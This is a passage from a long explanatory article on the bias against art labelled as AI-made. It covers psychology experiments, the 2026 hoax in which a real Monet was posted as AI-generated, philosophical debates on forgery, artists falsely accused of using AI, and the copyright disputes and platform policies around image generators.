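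De Rooij found that the studies' results varied more than chance would explain, even after allowing for differences in design, and concluded that the bias is unlikely to be a fixed feature of how people respond to AI art. For liking, for example, Bellaiche and colleagues found an effect size of 0.17, Horton and colleagues found 0.25, and Wang and colleagues found 0.42 when they placed the two labels side by side.

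The size of the penalty varied with the participants' age, the style of the art, the source of the images and the setting. Dolan reports more bias in online experiments than in those run in laboratories or galleries. Compared with abstract art, art with recognisable subjects had a smaller penalty for meaning but a larger one for emotional connection. Older participants were more biased than younger ones, and de Rooij suggests that resistance may fade from one generation to the next, as it did with photography.

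The age result conflicts with the American surveys, in which young adults were the most hostile to AI pictures. One possible reason is that the search ended in September 2024 and the surveys are more recent. Another is that online experiments often recruit working adults and laboratory experiments often recruit students, so the effects of age and setting may be hard to separate. Bellaiche and colleagues compared people within one experiment and found no relationship between age and the penalty. The evidence for a generational change is therefore weak, and the surveys suggest that any change may be in the opposite direction.

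De Rooij also objects that many of the experiments present AI as an artist working alone, although artists who use AI usually treat it as a material or tool. Telling people that a machine replaced the artist could provoke more hostility than most real pictures would. De Rooij now has funding to study the question in more realistic settings, such as galleries and museums.

### Less effort

One possible explanation for the lower ratings is that people value work that was hard to make, and making a picture with AI seems easy. The label does change how much work people imagine. When Horton and colleagues asked how long one painting had taken to make, participants guessed 36 hours on average if it was labelled as made by a person and 18 hours if it was labelled as made by AI.

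*Will people embrace AI art?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports two pilot studies and five experiments on what the researchers call the AI-label effect. One of these studies tested effort directly, using an invented AI called SuperPainter. Sixty Chinese students read that a company had spent four years and 500 million yuan developing SuperPainter, and that it needed 30 to 40 minutes for each painting. They then rated 78 AI-made paintings, labelled in equal numbers as the work of human artists, an ordinary AI or SuperPainter.

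The students ranked humans first for effort, SuperPainter second and the ordinary AI last. Their ratings of creativity, aesthetic value and delicacy followed the same order. However, they did not like SuperPainter's paintings significantly more than the ordinary AI's, and they liked the paintings labelled as human work best. Apparent effort seems to make people respect a machine somewhat more, but not like its pictures more. The added respect may instead come from the system's cost, since a student who reads that it cost 500 million yuan may expect it to be better.

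In their second experiment, Bellaiche and colleagues asked participants how much effort each painting had taken. When participants thought a painting had taken a great deal of effort, they liked it more under the human label. At all lower levels of effort, they liked it slightly more under the AI label, after the analysis also adjusted for how much emotion, meaning and story they found in the painting. So most of the drop in liking under the AI label is associated with these other judgments. But people who like a painting probably also rate it higher for effort and emotion, and the analysis cannot show which comes first.

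### No mind behind the picture

Another explanation is that an AI picture has nobody behind it who felt or intended anything. People appear to believe that AI has no feelings. When Malecki and colleagues asked participants whether AI can feel emotions such as joy, the average answer was about 1.4 on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Seeing a picture credited to AI did not change this view.

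If the lack of a mind is the problem, the penalty should grow when viewers try to work out what a picture means. Wang and colleagues tested this with 126 students. Half had to rely on first impressions. They saw each painting for half a second while remembering a four-digit number, and had 2.5 seconds to rate it. The other half looked for at least five seconds and were told to think about the painting's intended meaning. To make sure that nobody missed the label, everyone had to click a matching button before the painting appeared.

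| Average liking out of 7 | Human label | AI label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First impressions | 5.39 | 5.27 | 0.11 |
| Careful reflection | 5.24 | 4.79 | 0.45 |

The penalty for the AI label was four times as large among students who reflected (calculated from unrounded averages). Reflection slightly lowered the ratings of human-labelled paintings and lowered those of AI-labelled ones much more. This supports the idea that people dislike AI pictures less for how they look than because they search them for meaning and don't find it. But the instructions may have produced some of the difference, since being asked to consider the intended meaning of a picture that supposedly nobody intended is an obvious reason to rate it lower.

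In a third experiment, Wang and colleagues added about 30 words of description to each painting for some of their 127 participants. One description mentioned a lone figure in a snowy forest and suggested that the muted greys might evoke stillness or longing. The descriptions never mentioned a maker and were the same under both labels, but they reduced the gap in liking, mainly by making the AI-labelled paintings seem more interesting. People can apparently find meaning in a picture without believing that anyone put it there, if something encourages them to look for it. The participants may also have assumed that a person had chosen the words, although GPT-4 had drafted them and the researchers had edited them.

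Telling people that a human had a larger part in making the picture had less effect. In *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty*, Khan, Mikalonytė and colleagues (2026) showed 774 people in Britain identical paintings and said that an artist had made them by hand, with an ordinary image generator, or with a generator trained on the artist's own earlier work. Participants gave the artist more credit for using the personalised generator than the ordinary one, and were more willing to call the artist the author. But they did not find the paintings more beautiful and were no more willing to call them true art.

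Zhang and colleagues tried to change the role of emotion by asking some students to concentrate on the feelings in a painting and others on its technique. The instructions failed, and both groups reported paying about the same attention to emotion. Students paid more attention to emotion when the label said that a person had made the painting, and they rated those paintings higher. The researchers found this link in an unplanned analysis, so it is more a reason to run another experiment than a test of the explanation.

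### A threat to human uniqueness

A machine that makes good art threatens the belief that only humans can be creative, and people who hold that belief could defend it by judging the art less good. Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023), in *Defending humankind*, tested this idea in four experiments with 1,708 participants and found that people preferred the same artwork less when it was labeled as AI-made. The label made the work seem less creative and inspire less awe, and Chen and colleagues note that it did so especially among people who think creativity is uniquely human.

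This is what the explanation predicts, but only the label was assigned at random. Participants already held their beliefs about creativity, so other traits that go with those beliefs could explain the result. For example, someone who thinks that only humans can create may also care more about effort or intention, and may rate the picture lower for that reason.

Zhang and colleagues varied whether students were told that AI threatened artists' jobs. They asked 120 students to help a company evaluate an AI painting model. Each student chose between two paintings 40 times, with one labelled as the work of the company's employees and the other as AI-made. Half of the students read that the model would assist the artists and reduce their workload, and the others read that the company was thinking of using it to replace the artists. Both groups more often chose the paintings labelled as the employees'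 work, but the margin was larger in the group that read about replacement.

It is hard to know what the students in the second group were judging, because they had read that the company would consider cutting artists' jobs if the model performed well. A student could prefer the AI painting and still vote for the other one to protect somebody's job. The experiment shows that people take the consequences for artists into account when they have the chance, but it gives little reason to think that the threat made the AI paintings look worse.

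Seeing a single picture credited to AI also did not make Malecki and colleagues' participants feel more threatened. They were no more worried about AI taking jobs or blurring what it means to be human, and no more negative about careers in art, than participants who had seen no picture. Those who liked the AI-credited picture more were somewhat less worried about jobs, but the link was weak and could run in either direction.

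The evidence is mixed on whether general attitudes to AI affect the penalty. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller penalty among students who were more positive about AI, and Bellaiche and colleagues found something similar for profundity and worth. But Horton and colleagues found the penalty regardless of how participants felt about AI, so it may not require hostility to the technology.

### Contrast

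A gap between the two labels does not have to mean that people think less of AI work. They may instead think more of human work when there is AI work to compare it with. Horton and colleagues separated the two by showing 789 people the same two paintings in the same order and changing only the labels. These are the creativity ratings of the second painting:

| Label on the first painting | Label on the second painting | Rating of the second painting |
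|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 4.62 |
| AI | Human | 4.85 |
| Human | AI | 4.24 |

Compared with two human labels, the AI label lowered the second painting's rating by 0.38 points, while a human label after an AI one raised it by 0.23. The gap between the last two rows is therefore 0.61 points, and more than a third of it comes from a higher opinion of human work. The increase also appeared in a representative sample of 709 Americans with a wider selection of pictures, where the rating rose from 4.95 to 5.14. This effect is small, but it means that part of the apparent AI penalty in experiments that mix the two labels comes from higher ratings for work labelled human.

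The same comparison affects how viewers divide the credit when an artist works with AI. In another experiment, 527 Americans saw a painting presented as the joint work of a fictional artist, Avery Taylor, and an AI program. Those who had just seen an AI-labelled painting thought Taylor had done 54% of the work, compared with 37% for those who had just seen a human-labelled one. On average, participants valued the joint work less than a painting by a person and more than one by AI alone.

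### When the penalty shrinks or disappears

Some experiments have found little or no penalty. Bellaiche and colleagues and Malecki and colleagues both cite studies from 2019 and 2020 in which people rated art about the same regardless of who or what they thought had made it. Larger experiments have since found conditions in which most of the penalty disappears, which makes the earlier results harder to dismiss as accidents.

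One such condition is the absence of a comparison. Horton and colleagues showed 415 people either unlabelled images or images that were all labelled as AI-made. The AI label lowered ratings of skill and likely price but did not significantly change ratings of qualities such as colour and complexity. People who saw the label were also less likely to call the images art, although 87% of them still accepted the vast majority as art. The unlabelled group may also have wondered whether AI was involved, since nobody told them that people had made the images. But the pattern was similar in a later experiment with explicit human labels, in which participants read that the paintings were physical works for sale in a gallery.

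The penalty can also appear without a comparison, since Malecki and colleagues found a moderate one among people who saw only one picture. This may be because their rating combined beauty with how meaningful the picture felt, and the penalty is usually largest for meaning. Viewing time also matters, as shown by the results from students who had half a second to look at each painting.

The label's effect also depends on the kind of work. In their last experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked 102 students to rate proposed uses for unfamiliar materials, such as making belts from a flexible resin. Some students saw labels crediting half of the ideas to AI and half to earlier participants. They rated both sets of ideas about equally for novelty and usefulness. The statistical evidence that the label made no difference was moderate for usefulness and weak for novelty.

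That result fits several of the explanations. A resin belt works equally well whoever thought of it, and people don't look for feelings in it or admire the hours that went into the idea. The result does suggest that people don't rate something lower simply because it came from a machine.

### Whether participants guess the purpose

In many of these experiments, participants can easily guess what the researchers are testing. Someone who sees 30 paintings marked "AI" or "human", and has to confirm the label each time, will soon suspect that the study is about the labels. They might then give the ratings they think the researchers expect, which psychologists call a demand effect. They might also use the ratings to express an opinion about AI, regardless of what they think of the painting.

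The purpose of an experiment is harder to guess when each person sees only one label. Malecki and colleagues still found a moderate penalty with this design, so demand effects probably do not explain the whole result. The students who rated uses for resin are further evidence, because they saw both labels and could have guessed the purpose just as easily, yet did not rate the AI ideas lower. However, they may have expected people to be biased about art but fair about resin.

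Demand effects are a more serious problem for the experiments on causes. The students who read about SuperPainter's enormous budget, or about artists losing their jobs, had a strong hint about how they were expected to answer. The evidence that the label lowers ratings is therefore stronger than the evidence about why it does.

### What ratings say about money

The label has some of its largest effects on price. In Horton and colleagues' experiment with two paintings, the AI label reduced the average estimate of the second painting's value by about a quarter. In their last experiment, value estimates were 62% lower for AI-labelled paintings than for human-labelled ones. Results this far apart suggest that people have no firm idea what an unfamiliar painting is worth, and that the label strongly influences their guess.

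But the participants were estimating a value, not buying anything, and someone can love a picture while correctly guessing that it would sell for little. AI can produce a similar picture in seconds, and things in unlimited supply are usually cheap. A low estimate may therefore reflect an understanding of the market more than a dislike of the picture.

Liking ratings are an equally poor guide to what people would pay. The label affects liking much less than it affects estimated value, so a buyer might enjoy an AI picture nearly as much as a human one and still refuse to pay the same price. To test this, a researcher would have to offer the same print for sale under different labels and count how many people bought it under each.

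## The real Monet that was posted as AI-made

On 12 May 2026, an anonymous conceptual artist known as SHL0MS posted a picture of a real Claude Monet water lily painting on X (formerly Twitter). SHL0MS claimed to have just generated the picture with AI in Monet's style, and asked people to explain "in as much detail as possible" what made it "inferior to a real Monet painting".

In most label experiments, researchers present AI pictures as human work and ask for ratings. SHL0MS instead presented a real Monet as AI-made to a huge audience and asked for reasons. The replies show many of the objections people have to AI pictures, but they are a poor measure of how many people share them.

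### The post and the replies

The picture was a detail from a canvas that Monet painted around 1915, one of about 250 in his *Water Lilies* series. The whole canvas is two metres wide and belongs to a museum in Munich, according to the Neue Pinakothek's *Water Lilies* catalogue entry. SHL0MS told Meier (2026), in *How SHL0MS Turned a Monet Water Lilies Painting Into Viral Performance Art*, that the main requirement was a Monet people would not instantly recognise. The file was a fairly high-resolution scan from Wikimedia, and a reverse image search would have identified it at once. SHL0MS added X's official "Made with AI" label to make the claim more convincing.

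PetaPixel's *Someone Shared a Real Monet Painting as AI and Asked for Critiques* (2026) quotes 17 of the critics, 15 of whom pointed to a flaw they thought they could see. One complained that the reflection of a tree ran into the lily pads "with no regard for spatial depth or contrast". Another said that the AI could not tell reflections from submerged plants and was mixing the two at random. Someone else drew red lines over this picture and another of Monet's water lily paintings to argue that the eye moved sensibly around only one of them. The critics also disagreed about the colours, which one found dull and another found too distinct and contrasting.

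Other people said the picture lacked something less visible. A self-described amateur said it did not make him feel anything and called it "just a colorful wallpaper pattern". *Devious Prankster Posts Real Monet Painting, Tells People It's AI-Generated* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a reply that compared the picture to a student's study from a museum visit, with "some spark missing".

A few people were not fooled. The art historian A.V. Marraccini identified the picture as a detail from a late Monet, because its brushstrokes resembled those of his *Agapanthus* in the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Marraccini added that Monet used more lilac and purple late in life, when his perception of colour had changed. One of the critics had singled out the purple around the lily pads as "decidedly worse than most Monet". The oil painter Kendric Tonn disagreed that the picture lacked depth and found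 the paint texture believable, though he did not say that the picture was genuine. His verdict was "not a top-tier Monet, but it's a very credible Monet".

People learned within hours that the picture was a real Monet, according to Fakewhale's *The Fake AI Image That Was Actually Monet* (2026). Many critics deleted their replies, but SHL0MS and others had saved screenshots. Some people still insisted that the picture looked AI-made, and others now argued that it was a poor example of the series. A few deleted their accounts, which SHL0MS said was sad, and some sent SHL0MS death threats.

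Two days after the post, SHL0MS issued the image as an NFT, a tradeable token on a public digital ledger, under the title *Inferior Image*. Asked about the title, the artist told Meier that "the Monet was not inferior; the way of seeing was". A collector of early AI art later bought the NFT for about $43,000. SHL0MS regards the episode, including the replies, as performance art about a bias that people would not have believed in without a demonstration.

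### What the hoax can and cannot show

The headline *6.7 million people thought they were ripping apart an AI-generated Monet painting* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents the number of views as the number of critics. A view means only that X displayed the post to someone, who may have scrolled past it, admired the picture or recognised it. *How an 'AI' Monet painting fooled 7M people* (John, 2026) reports thousands of replies, while Semafor mentions hundreds. Even 5,000 critical replies would be fewer than one for every thousand views.

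The people who replied were also unlikely to be typical, because they chose to answer a question worded as if the picture were worse than a real Monet. Someone who thought it just as good could only object to the question. Many people objected, insulted SHL0MS, or attacked AI in general. SHL0MS answered them with stock responses to the most common objections, pressing them to accept that the picture was AI-made and criticise what they could see. SHL0MS then reposted the replies that did so, to let later visitors find them together, and so was partly responsible for the collection that made the critics look foolish.

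The hoax also lacked a comparison group, so nobody knows what the same people would have written about the same image under Monet's name if asked why it was inferior to his best work. They might have found many faults, since even Tonn did not think it was among his best. Some complaints may have been fair criticisms of the image on the screen. Several people said it had no focal point or coherent composition, and SHL0MS had cropped it, so they were judging a composition that Monet never chose. Others missed the texture of paint, which a scan of a two-metre canvas partly loses. An experiment that showed people this image under different labels and asked a neutral question could separate such complaints from the effect of the label.

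Even without a comparison group, we can tell that some of the replies were wrong. They described the reflections as random noise, or said a machine had confused them with submerged plants, mistaking Monet's brushwork for evidence of how a computer works. The hoax therefore shows that a false label can lead some people to see specific faults that are not there and to explain them in technical detail. It doesn't show how common this is. The controlled experiments are better evidence on that, and they mostly find that an AI label only slightly reduces how much people like a picture on average.

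Meier was surprised that people had not searched for the image, and SHL0MS suggested that suspicion of AI had replaced the instinct to check. But the critics did not need to be suspicious, because the person who posted the picture had told them it was AI-made. Believing this was sensible, since people have obvious reasons to pass off AI work as their own and few reasons to present human work as AI-made. However, the critics were wrong to claim that they could see proof in the picture itself.

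The artist also thinks the replies show that arguments against AI have changed. Critics used to argue that a generator could never produce a coherent picture, and pointed to six-fingered hands. Now, SHL0MS says, they assume that it can copy a Monet perfectly and object that the copy has no soul. The replies that PetaPixel published do not fit this account very well, since nearly all of them list visible faults. But they cannot disprove it, because SHL0MS had steered people towards that kind of criticism.

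### Van Meegeren's Vermeers

If the picture really had been AI-made and looked exactly the same, would people have been wrong to think less of it for that reason? Philosophers have discussed a very similar question about forgery. In *Artistic Crimes*, Dutton (1979) discusses it using the example of Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter whom critics between the wars refused to take seriously.

Van Meegeren decided to get even by forging a work by the seventeenth-century painter Johannes Vermeer. He planned to confess once the critics had praised it. He collected old canvases, ground his own lapis lazuli for blue, used only badger-hair brushes so that no modern bristle would be left in the paint, and found a way to produce convincing cracks. In 1937 the scholar Abraham Bredius called the result, *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, "the masterpiece of Johannes Vermeer of Delft". It made so much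 money that van Meegeren kept quiet and painted more than a dozen other fakes. One of his "Vermeers" ended up in the Nazi leader Hermann Göring's collection, and after the Second World War the authorities arrested van Meegeren because they believed he had sold a national treasure to the enemy. A few weeks later, he confessed to forgery. Some critics refused to believe him, but later tests on the lead in the paint proved him right.

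In both cases, people's beliefs about the maker shaped what they said they saw. Bredius praised a picture for qualities he thought only Vermeer could have given it, while people on X attacked the Monet for faults they thought only a machine could have produced. These cases could be used to argue that we should ignore the maker's name and judge only the picture.

The philosopher Alfred Lessing defended a version of this view in 1965, and so did the writer Arthur Koestler. The argument is that aesthetic merit depends on what we can perceive in a work, and discovering that a painting is a forgery changes nothing we can perceive in it, so the discovery cannot change its aesthetic merit. The discovery may still matter for other reasons, because the forger lied and the buyer paid too much. Lessing also thought that a forgery lacks originality, which depends on a work's place in the history of art.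 Koestler thought that anyone who prefers an original to a copy they cannot tell apart from it is at best confused and at worst a snob.

### Two replies to the argument from appearance

In *Languages of Art* (1968), Nelson Goodman disputed the second step. He imagined looking at Rembrandt's *Lucretia* beside a copy so good that he could not tell which was which. He argued that knowing one is a copy still matters, because he may be able to learn to see a difference between them, and that possibility changes how he should look at them now. Looking is a skill that improves with practice, so what someone can perceive can change.

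Van Meegeren's career supports this. Dutton, following a suggestion of Goodman's, thinks that each accepted forgery made the next one look more authentic, because experts were now comparing it with "Vermeers" that van Meegeren had painted. Van Meegeren's habits, such as painting faces with heavy-lidded, sunken eyes, gradually became more pronounced without anyone noticing. Today it is hard to see how the later fakes, which Dutton calls "poor van Meegerens and execrable Vermeers", fooled anybody.

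Goodman's argument works only if the information about a picture's origin is true. A person who studied SHL0MS's post to learn what AI pictures look like would have learned to suspect late Monets of being AI-made. The argument also gives no reason to care about origins when there is no difference to find, as with two identical digital files.

Dutton's reply covers that case too, because he rejects the first step, that merit depends only on what we perceive. He imagines Smith, who is thrilled by the speed and accuracy of a new recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Études*. Smith then learns that the pianist played at practice tempo and engineers sped up the tape. His enthusiasm disappears, although the sound is the same. Dutton thinks this reaction is perfectly reasonable, because Smith was admiring a feat that the pianist hadn't performed.

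Dutton argues that every work of art is partly a performance in this sense, even a painting whose maker died centuries ago. Italian painters of the fifteenth century, for example, had to give the Virgin Mary a red robe and a blue cloak, which made it hard to harmonise the colours. Ghirlandaio made the cloak smaller and toned it down with grey, while Filippino Lippi used it to cover the robe completely. Anyone can see that the colours in such a painting look pleasant together, but a viewer has to know about the painter's constraints to see them as the solution to a problem. On this view, a forgery is worse than a wrong name on a frame because it misrepresents what somebody achieved.

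A forgery can still have value. Dutton calls it philistine to care only about appearances, but equally philistine to decide that a painting is worthless the moment we learn it is a fake. Van Meegeren's achievement was to imitate seventeenth-century painting convincingly in the twentieth. Similarly, Smith might come to admire the engineers for their skill with the tape, but he cannot admire the pianist for it.

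An openly labelled AI picture is therefore not a forgery, since it misrepresents nothing. Dutton's argument gives viewers a reason to judge it as a different kind of achievement, by the people who built the generator and the person who wrote the prompt and chose the result. That achievement need not be small, although someone who typed one sentence and kept the first picture has not done much. The label experiments fit this account fairly well. The AI label lowers ratings of skill, meaning and price more than ratings of beauty, which we would expect if people were partly judging what somebody had done.

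A weak point in Dutton's argument is that he makes human achievement part of the concept of art. Someone who just wants a pleasant picture for the kitchen can reply that they never asked for art in that sense. Dutton also doubts that anyone, except perhaps an infant, ever responds only to how a work looks or sounds. That seems too strong, but perhaps few adults respond to a picture without any thought of its maker. Even in Alexander's blind test, most people believed that a person had made their favourite.

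### What people value in originals

Psychologists have also tested what people value in original art. *Art and authenticity* (Newman and Bloom, 2012) reports five experiments in which people read about an original object and an identical duplicate. These varied the type of object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture, and how the original and the duplicate came to exist. The results supported two explanations for the higher value of original art. People see the original as a unique creative act, which is close to Dutton's view. They also value the artist's physical contact with the work, as if something of the artist had rubbed off on it, which psychologists call contagion.

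A later experiment, described in Pacific Standard's *Why Original Artworks Move Us More Than Reproductions*, found that people were more likely to deny that a duplicate was the same painting if the artist had personally painted the original. Some explained that the artist had poured "heart and soul" into it. Newman stressed that these results show what people think makes originals valuable, not what actually does. *The Vanity of Small Differences* argues that contagion, even if its roots are magical, does not clearly lead people to wrong judgments about art.

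Contagion can hardly explain the reaction on X. Monet touched the canvas in Munich, but people on X saw a Wikimedia scan, which had no more physical contact with him than an AI image would. A scan can still show what he did with the paint, so of the two explanations, only the creative act gives someone looking at a screen a reason to prefer the Monet.

### Which of the replies were mistakes

Every critic on X was wrong about who had made the picture, because SHL0MS had lied to them. The important question is whether their objection would have been reasonable if the picture really had been AI-made.

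One reply quoted by Harrison Dupré objected to who made the picture and under what conditions, without inventing a fault in it. The commenter wrote that, unlike Monet, the AI model was not painting with bad eyesight and "dramatic gusto during a period of artistic rebellion in Paris". The history is shaky, since by 1915 Monet was about 75 and painting the garden at his home. But the complaint doesn't depend on how the picture looks. The commenter could have found an AI-made picture as beautiful as a real Monet and still have cared that a machine had made it.

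One writer called the picture an "incoherent muddle" of greens. Whether that is true does not depend on who painted it. If the writer would have found the same greens subtle under Monet's name, the label led to a mistake about the picture.

Many replies fall in between, because the words people use for art often describe both the picture and its maker. Dutton takes an example from the philosopher John Dewey, who imagined enjoying an object as a piece of primitive craft and then learning that it was an accident of nature. Dutton says we could still call it jagged or graceful, but no longer "witty" or "economical", because those words imply that somebody made it that way. Similarly, the complaint that the brushwork lacked intention sounds like a description of the picture, but people who think no one held a brush can reasonably make it before they have looked. They are mistaken only if they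 then offer the brushwork as proof that no one painted it.

The man who felt nothing was probably telling the truth about his feelings. The AI label may well have caused his indifference, since such labels lower ratings of emotion in experiments. But beliefs often affect how people feel about art, and a reader moved by a memoir may feel cheated on learning that the author made it up. The man's reply is doubtful only where he treats his lack of feeling as a fault in the picture, which he did by recommending that people look up other Monets to feel something.

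### Human artists accused of using AI

Monet could no longer be harmed, but living artists can lose work and reputation when people think their pictures were made with AI. In December 2022, the digital artist Ben Moran posted a fantasy illustration, *A Muse in Warzone*, on r/Art, a Reddit forum with more than 20 million members. A moderator decided it was AI-made, which the forum did not allow, and banned Moran permanently. HeyUpNow's *The Monet Deception* cites the ban as an example of a growing "witch hunt".

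Moran, who works in Vietnam, had painted the picture on commission and offered to show the moderators the working file. According to messages that Moran published, a moderator refused to believe that Moran had painted it, said it looked so much like AI work that it made no difference who had, and advised Moran to find another style.

That last argument undermines the reason for the rule. A ban on AI pictures makes sense if it matters who made a picture, but the moderator was now saying that only its appearance counted. Judging by appearance is also unfair to artists who work in popular styles. Generators learn those styles from them, so their pictures are the most likely to look machine-made, as Mitchell Stuart's giant ship did to most people in Alexander's test.

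Even a good judge will accuse many innocent people if most pictures are by humans. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 pictures, of which 100 are AI-made, and a moderator judges 85% of each kind correctly, about the accuracy that people achieved in the most successful portrait study. The moderator catches 85 of the AI pictures but also accuses 135 of the 900 human ones, so 61% of the 220 accused pictures are by human artists. Alexander's readers took 37% of human pictures for AI and recognised 58% of AI ones. At those rates, 85% of the accused pictures would be by human artists. If the moderator acted only on the most obvious cases, a smaller share of the accusations would be false, but more AI pictures would get through.

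The safer course is to ask for evidence from outside the picture, such as sketches, layered files or a recording of the work in progress. Artists who keep these have some protection if the moderator agrees to look at them. A signature no longer helps much. *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well* (May, 2026) reported in October 2026 that ChatGPT had been producing imitation *New Yorker* cartoons with real cartoonists' names on them. One, a drawing of Dolly Parton and Tim Curry among heavenly clouds, had Brendan Loper's signature in the corner. By Dutton's definition, this is closer to van Meegeren's forgeries than an ordinary AI picture is, because it credits Loper with a drawing he never made. Loper may also have to convince people that a cartoon with his name on it is not his, which is the opposite of Moran's problem.

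## Artists' protests and the copyright grievance

The forum that banned Ben Moran was enforcing a rule that many artists wanted everywhere. The argument had begun a few months earlier, in August 2022, when Jason Allen won the $300 first prize for digital art at the Colorado State Fair. Allen, who ran a tabletop games company, had made his picture, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, with Midjourney, a generator that had opened to the public that summer. The picture shows robed figures in a grand hall, in front of a huge round window full of light.

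Allen had put Midjourney's name on his entry, but two judges later said that they had not realised it was an AI program and that they would have given him the prize anyway. Many artists who heard about the win online were furious. Some thought Allen had cheated, and others expected companies to stop paying people to draw. Allen's comment to the *New York Times*, "A.I. won. Humans lost," did not calm them.

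Allen told the US Copyright Office that he had entered at least 624 prompts before editing the result. In 2023 the Office refused to register the picture because he would not give up his claim to the parts Midjourney had generated. He sued the following year, complaining that other people were using his picture without paying him. By then, many artists were also complaining that the companies that made the generators were using their work without paying them.

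### The protest on ArtStation

ArtStation is a website where professional artists, especially game artists, post their portfolios. Plunkett (2026), in *ArtStation Has New Owners*, estimates that 90 to 95% of the portfolio links in an art column Plunkett ran for over a decade went to ArtStation. In December 2022, artists who had noticed AI pictures among the popular work on the site's front page posted the same image, the letters "AI" crossed out in red, until it filled the page. According to Kotaku Australia, moderators removed many of the early copies, which made people angrier.

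The protesters objected both to AI companies using their work and to AI pictures taking up space on the site. One of them, julianb, called the use of artists' work without their consent "unacceptable" and also feared that AI pictures would drown out human ones because people can make them so quickly. In 80 Level's *ArtStation's Artists Have United in Protest Against AI-Generated Images*, Jon Neimeister, who led 2D art for the game *SMITE*, said that art directors use ArtStation to find people to hire, and predicted that they would leave if AI art flooded it. Neimeister thought proper tags and filters might be enough, but a storyboard artist in the same article wanted a complete ban.

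Kotaku reported that Epic Games, which owned ArtStation, replied that its guidelines did not prohibit AI tools. ArtStation then published an FAQ saying it did not want to become "a gatekeeper with site terms that stifle AI research and commercialization". The most popular reply was "I would like to ratio ArtStation", meaning that its author hoped to get more likes than ArtStation had. The reply had 14,600 likes when PC Gamer published *World's biggest art portfolio site embroiled in user protest against AI art*.

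ArtStation's *NoAI Tagging on Projects* (2022) describes a tag that artists had to switch on themselves. The tag added an instruction to the page's code for AI companies' programs not to use the work, but it could not stop a program that ignored the instruction. New terms of service also forbade the companies to train on tagged work. ArtStation said that artists who did not use the tag were neither allowing nor forbidding training, and it left their work to copyright law.

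In August 2026 Epic sold the site to KitBash, which makes 3D models and tools for artists (Epic Games, *Kitbash Acquires ArtStation and Sketchfab*, 2026). 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work* reports that the new owner reversed the default the following month, switching the NoAI tag on for all new and existing projects. ArtStation also began working with Cloudflare, a web security company, to block crawlers, the programs that collect pictures from websites in bulk. It admitted that no measure could make public pictures impossible to copy. Plunkett found that artists' reactions mostly fell between "finally" and "fine, but it's too late", because AI companies had already had years to copy the work.

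AI pictures could stay on the site, though. Foley (2026), in *ArtStation is taking action against AI art*, asked why ArtStation does not simply ban them, a question artists thought the site was avoiding.

In November ArtStation took another step in that direction by requiring people who upload a picture to declare whether it is mainly AI-generated, a mixture, or made entirely without generative AI. According to Creative Bloq's *Is ArtStation's new AI art policy good enough?*, the site hides declared AI pictures by default and lets users report undeclared ones. On the strictest setting, a few reports are enough to hide a picture. For most visitors this comes close to a ban on declared AI pictures. The policy relies on users' guesses to catch undeclared ones, and human artists who work in popular styles may attract the same suspicion that Moran did.

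A stricter policy might also be good for the site. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* found that creators became less active on the Chinese art platform Lofter after it launched an AI image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom, also Chinese, after it prohibited AI art. The study covers only two platforms, and launching a generator is a stronger statement than tolerating other people's AI pictures, as ArtStation did. But the results are what the protesters would have predicted. The fan convention Comic-Con also moved to a complete ban after artists objected, having previously let people exhibit AI work in its art show but not sell it, as 404 Media's *Comic-Con Bans AI Art After Artist Pushback* reports.

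### Four complaints

Artists often make several complaints about AI pictures at once, but the law treats those complaints very differently. A hypothetical American illustrator, Mara, draws foxes for children's books and posts her work online. Four things could happen to her.

| What happens | Does US copyright law cover it? | Other law that might help |
|---|---|---|
| A company downloads her drawings and trains a generator on them | Yes, but the company may have a defence called fair use | Contract law, if the website's terms forbid it |
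| Someone asks the generator for foxes in Mara's style | No, unless a picture comes too close to one of her own drawings or characters | Little |
| Someone posts an AI fox with Mara's signature on it | Mostly not, because copyright does not protect a name | Trade mark law and laws on false endorsement and publicity |
| Her publisher stops hiring her and uses the generator | No, although lost sales can weaken the company's fair use defence | Little, unless she has a contract |

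Fair use lets people copy protected work without permission in some circumstances, such as quoting a book in a review. US judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much of it the person copied, and the effect on the market for it. No single factor decides the matter, so two judges can disagree on similar facts.

Complaints about training also come from people and companies without a recognisable style. In July 2026 a company that photographs cars sued three firms for using at least 100,000 of its photos to train image generators, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. Users are unlikely to ask for images in that company's style, but it says it should have had a choice about the use of its photos.

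### Ghibli pictures and the question of style

In March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT. Within days, social media was full of wedding photos, pet pictures and memes redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese company that made *My Neighbour Totoro* and *Spirited Away*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used an image in this style as his profile picture, and the White House posted one of a weeping woman under arrest.

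Opponents shared a 2016 clip of Studio Ghibli's co-founder, Hayao Miyazaki, calling an AI demonstration "an insult to life itself". He was reacting to a program that had taught a grotesque human figure to crawl with its head, which reminded him of a disabled friend. He may well dislike the Ghibli-style AI pictures too, but the clip is not evidence that he does.

Most of these pictures are hard to challenge under US copyright law, which protects particular works and characters but not styles. A picture of Totoro could infringe the studio's copyright, but a picture of somebody's own dog with soft colours and round eyes probably would not. Artists also benefit from this rule. If a style could be owned, the first Impressionist could have required the others to get a licence, and a large studio today could sue any young animator who had learned from its films.

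But that rule developed when imitating another artist took skill and time, which limited the number of imitators. Image generators remove that limit, so artists can reasonably feel that the rule is less fair to them than it used to be, even if the law hasn't changed.

Some companies have stricter rules of their own. In 2025 OpenAI said its generator refused requests for the style of an individual living artist but allowed broader studio styles. The distinction meant little for Ghibli, because Miyazaki was alive and the style people wanted was largely his. Adobe's *Content Policy* goes further and forbids people who sell AI pictures through its stock library to use artists' names, film titles, or phrases such as "in the style of" in their prompts.

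A Japanese trade association that represents Studio Ghibli and other publishers protested to OpenAI in autumn 2025, after the release of its video generator Sora 2. The association asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' work without permission. This complaint was about copying, and the studio has a stronger case on that than on imitation of its style.

### Names and signatures

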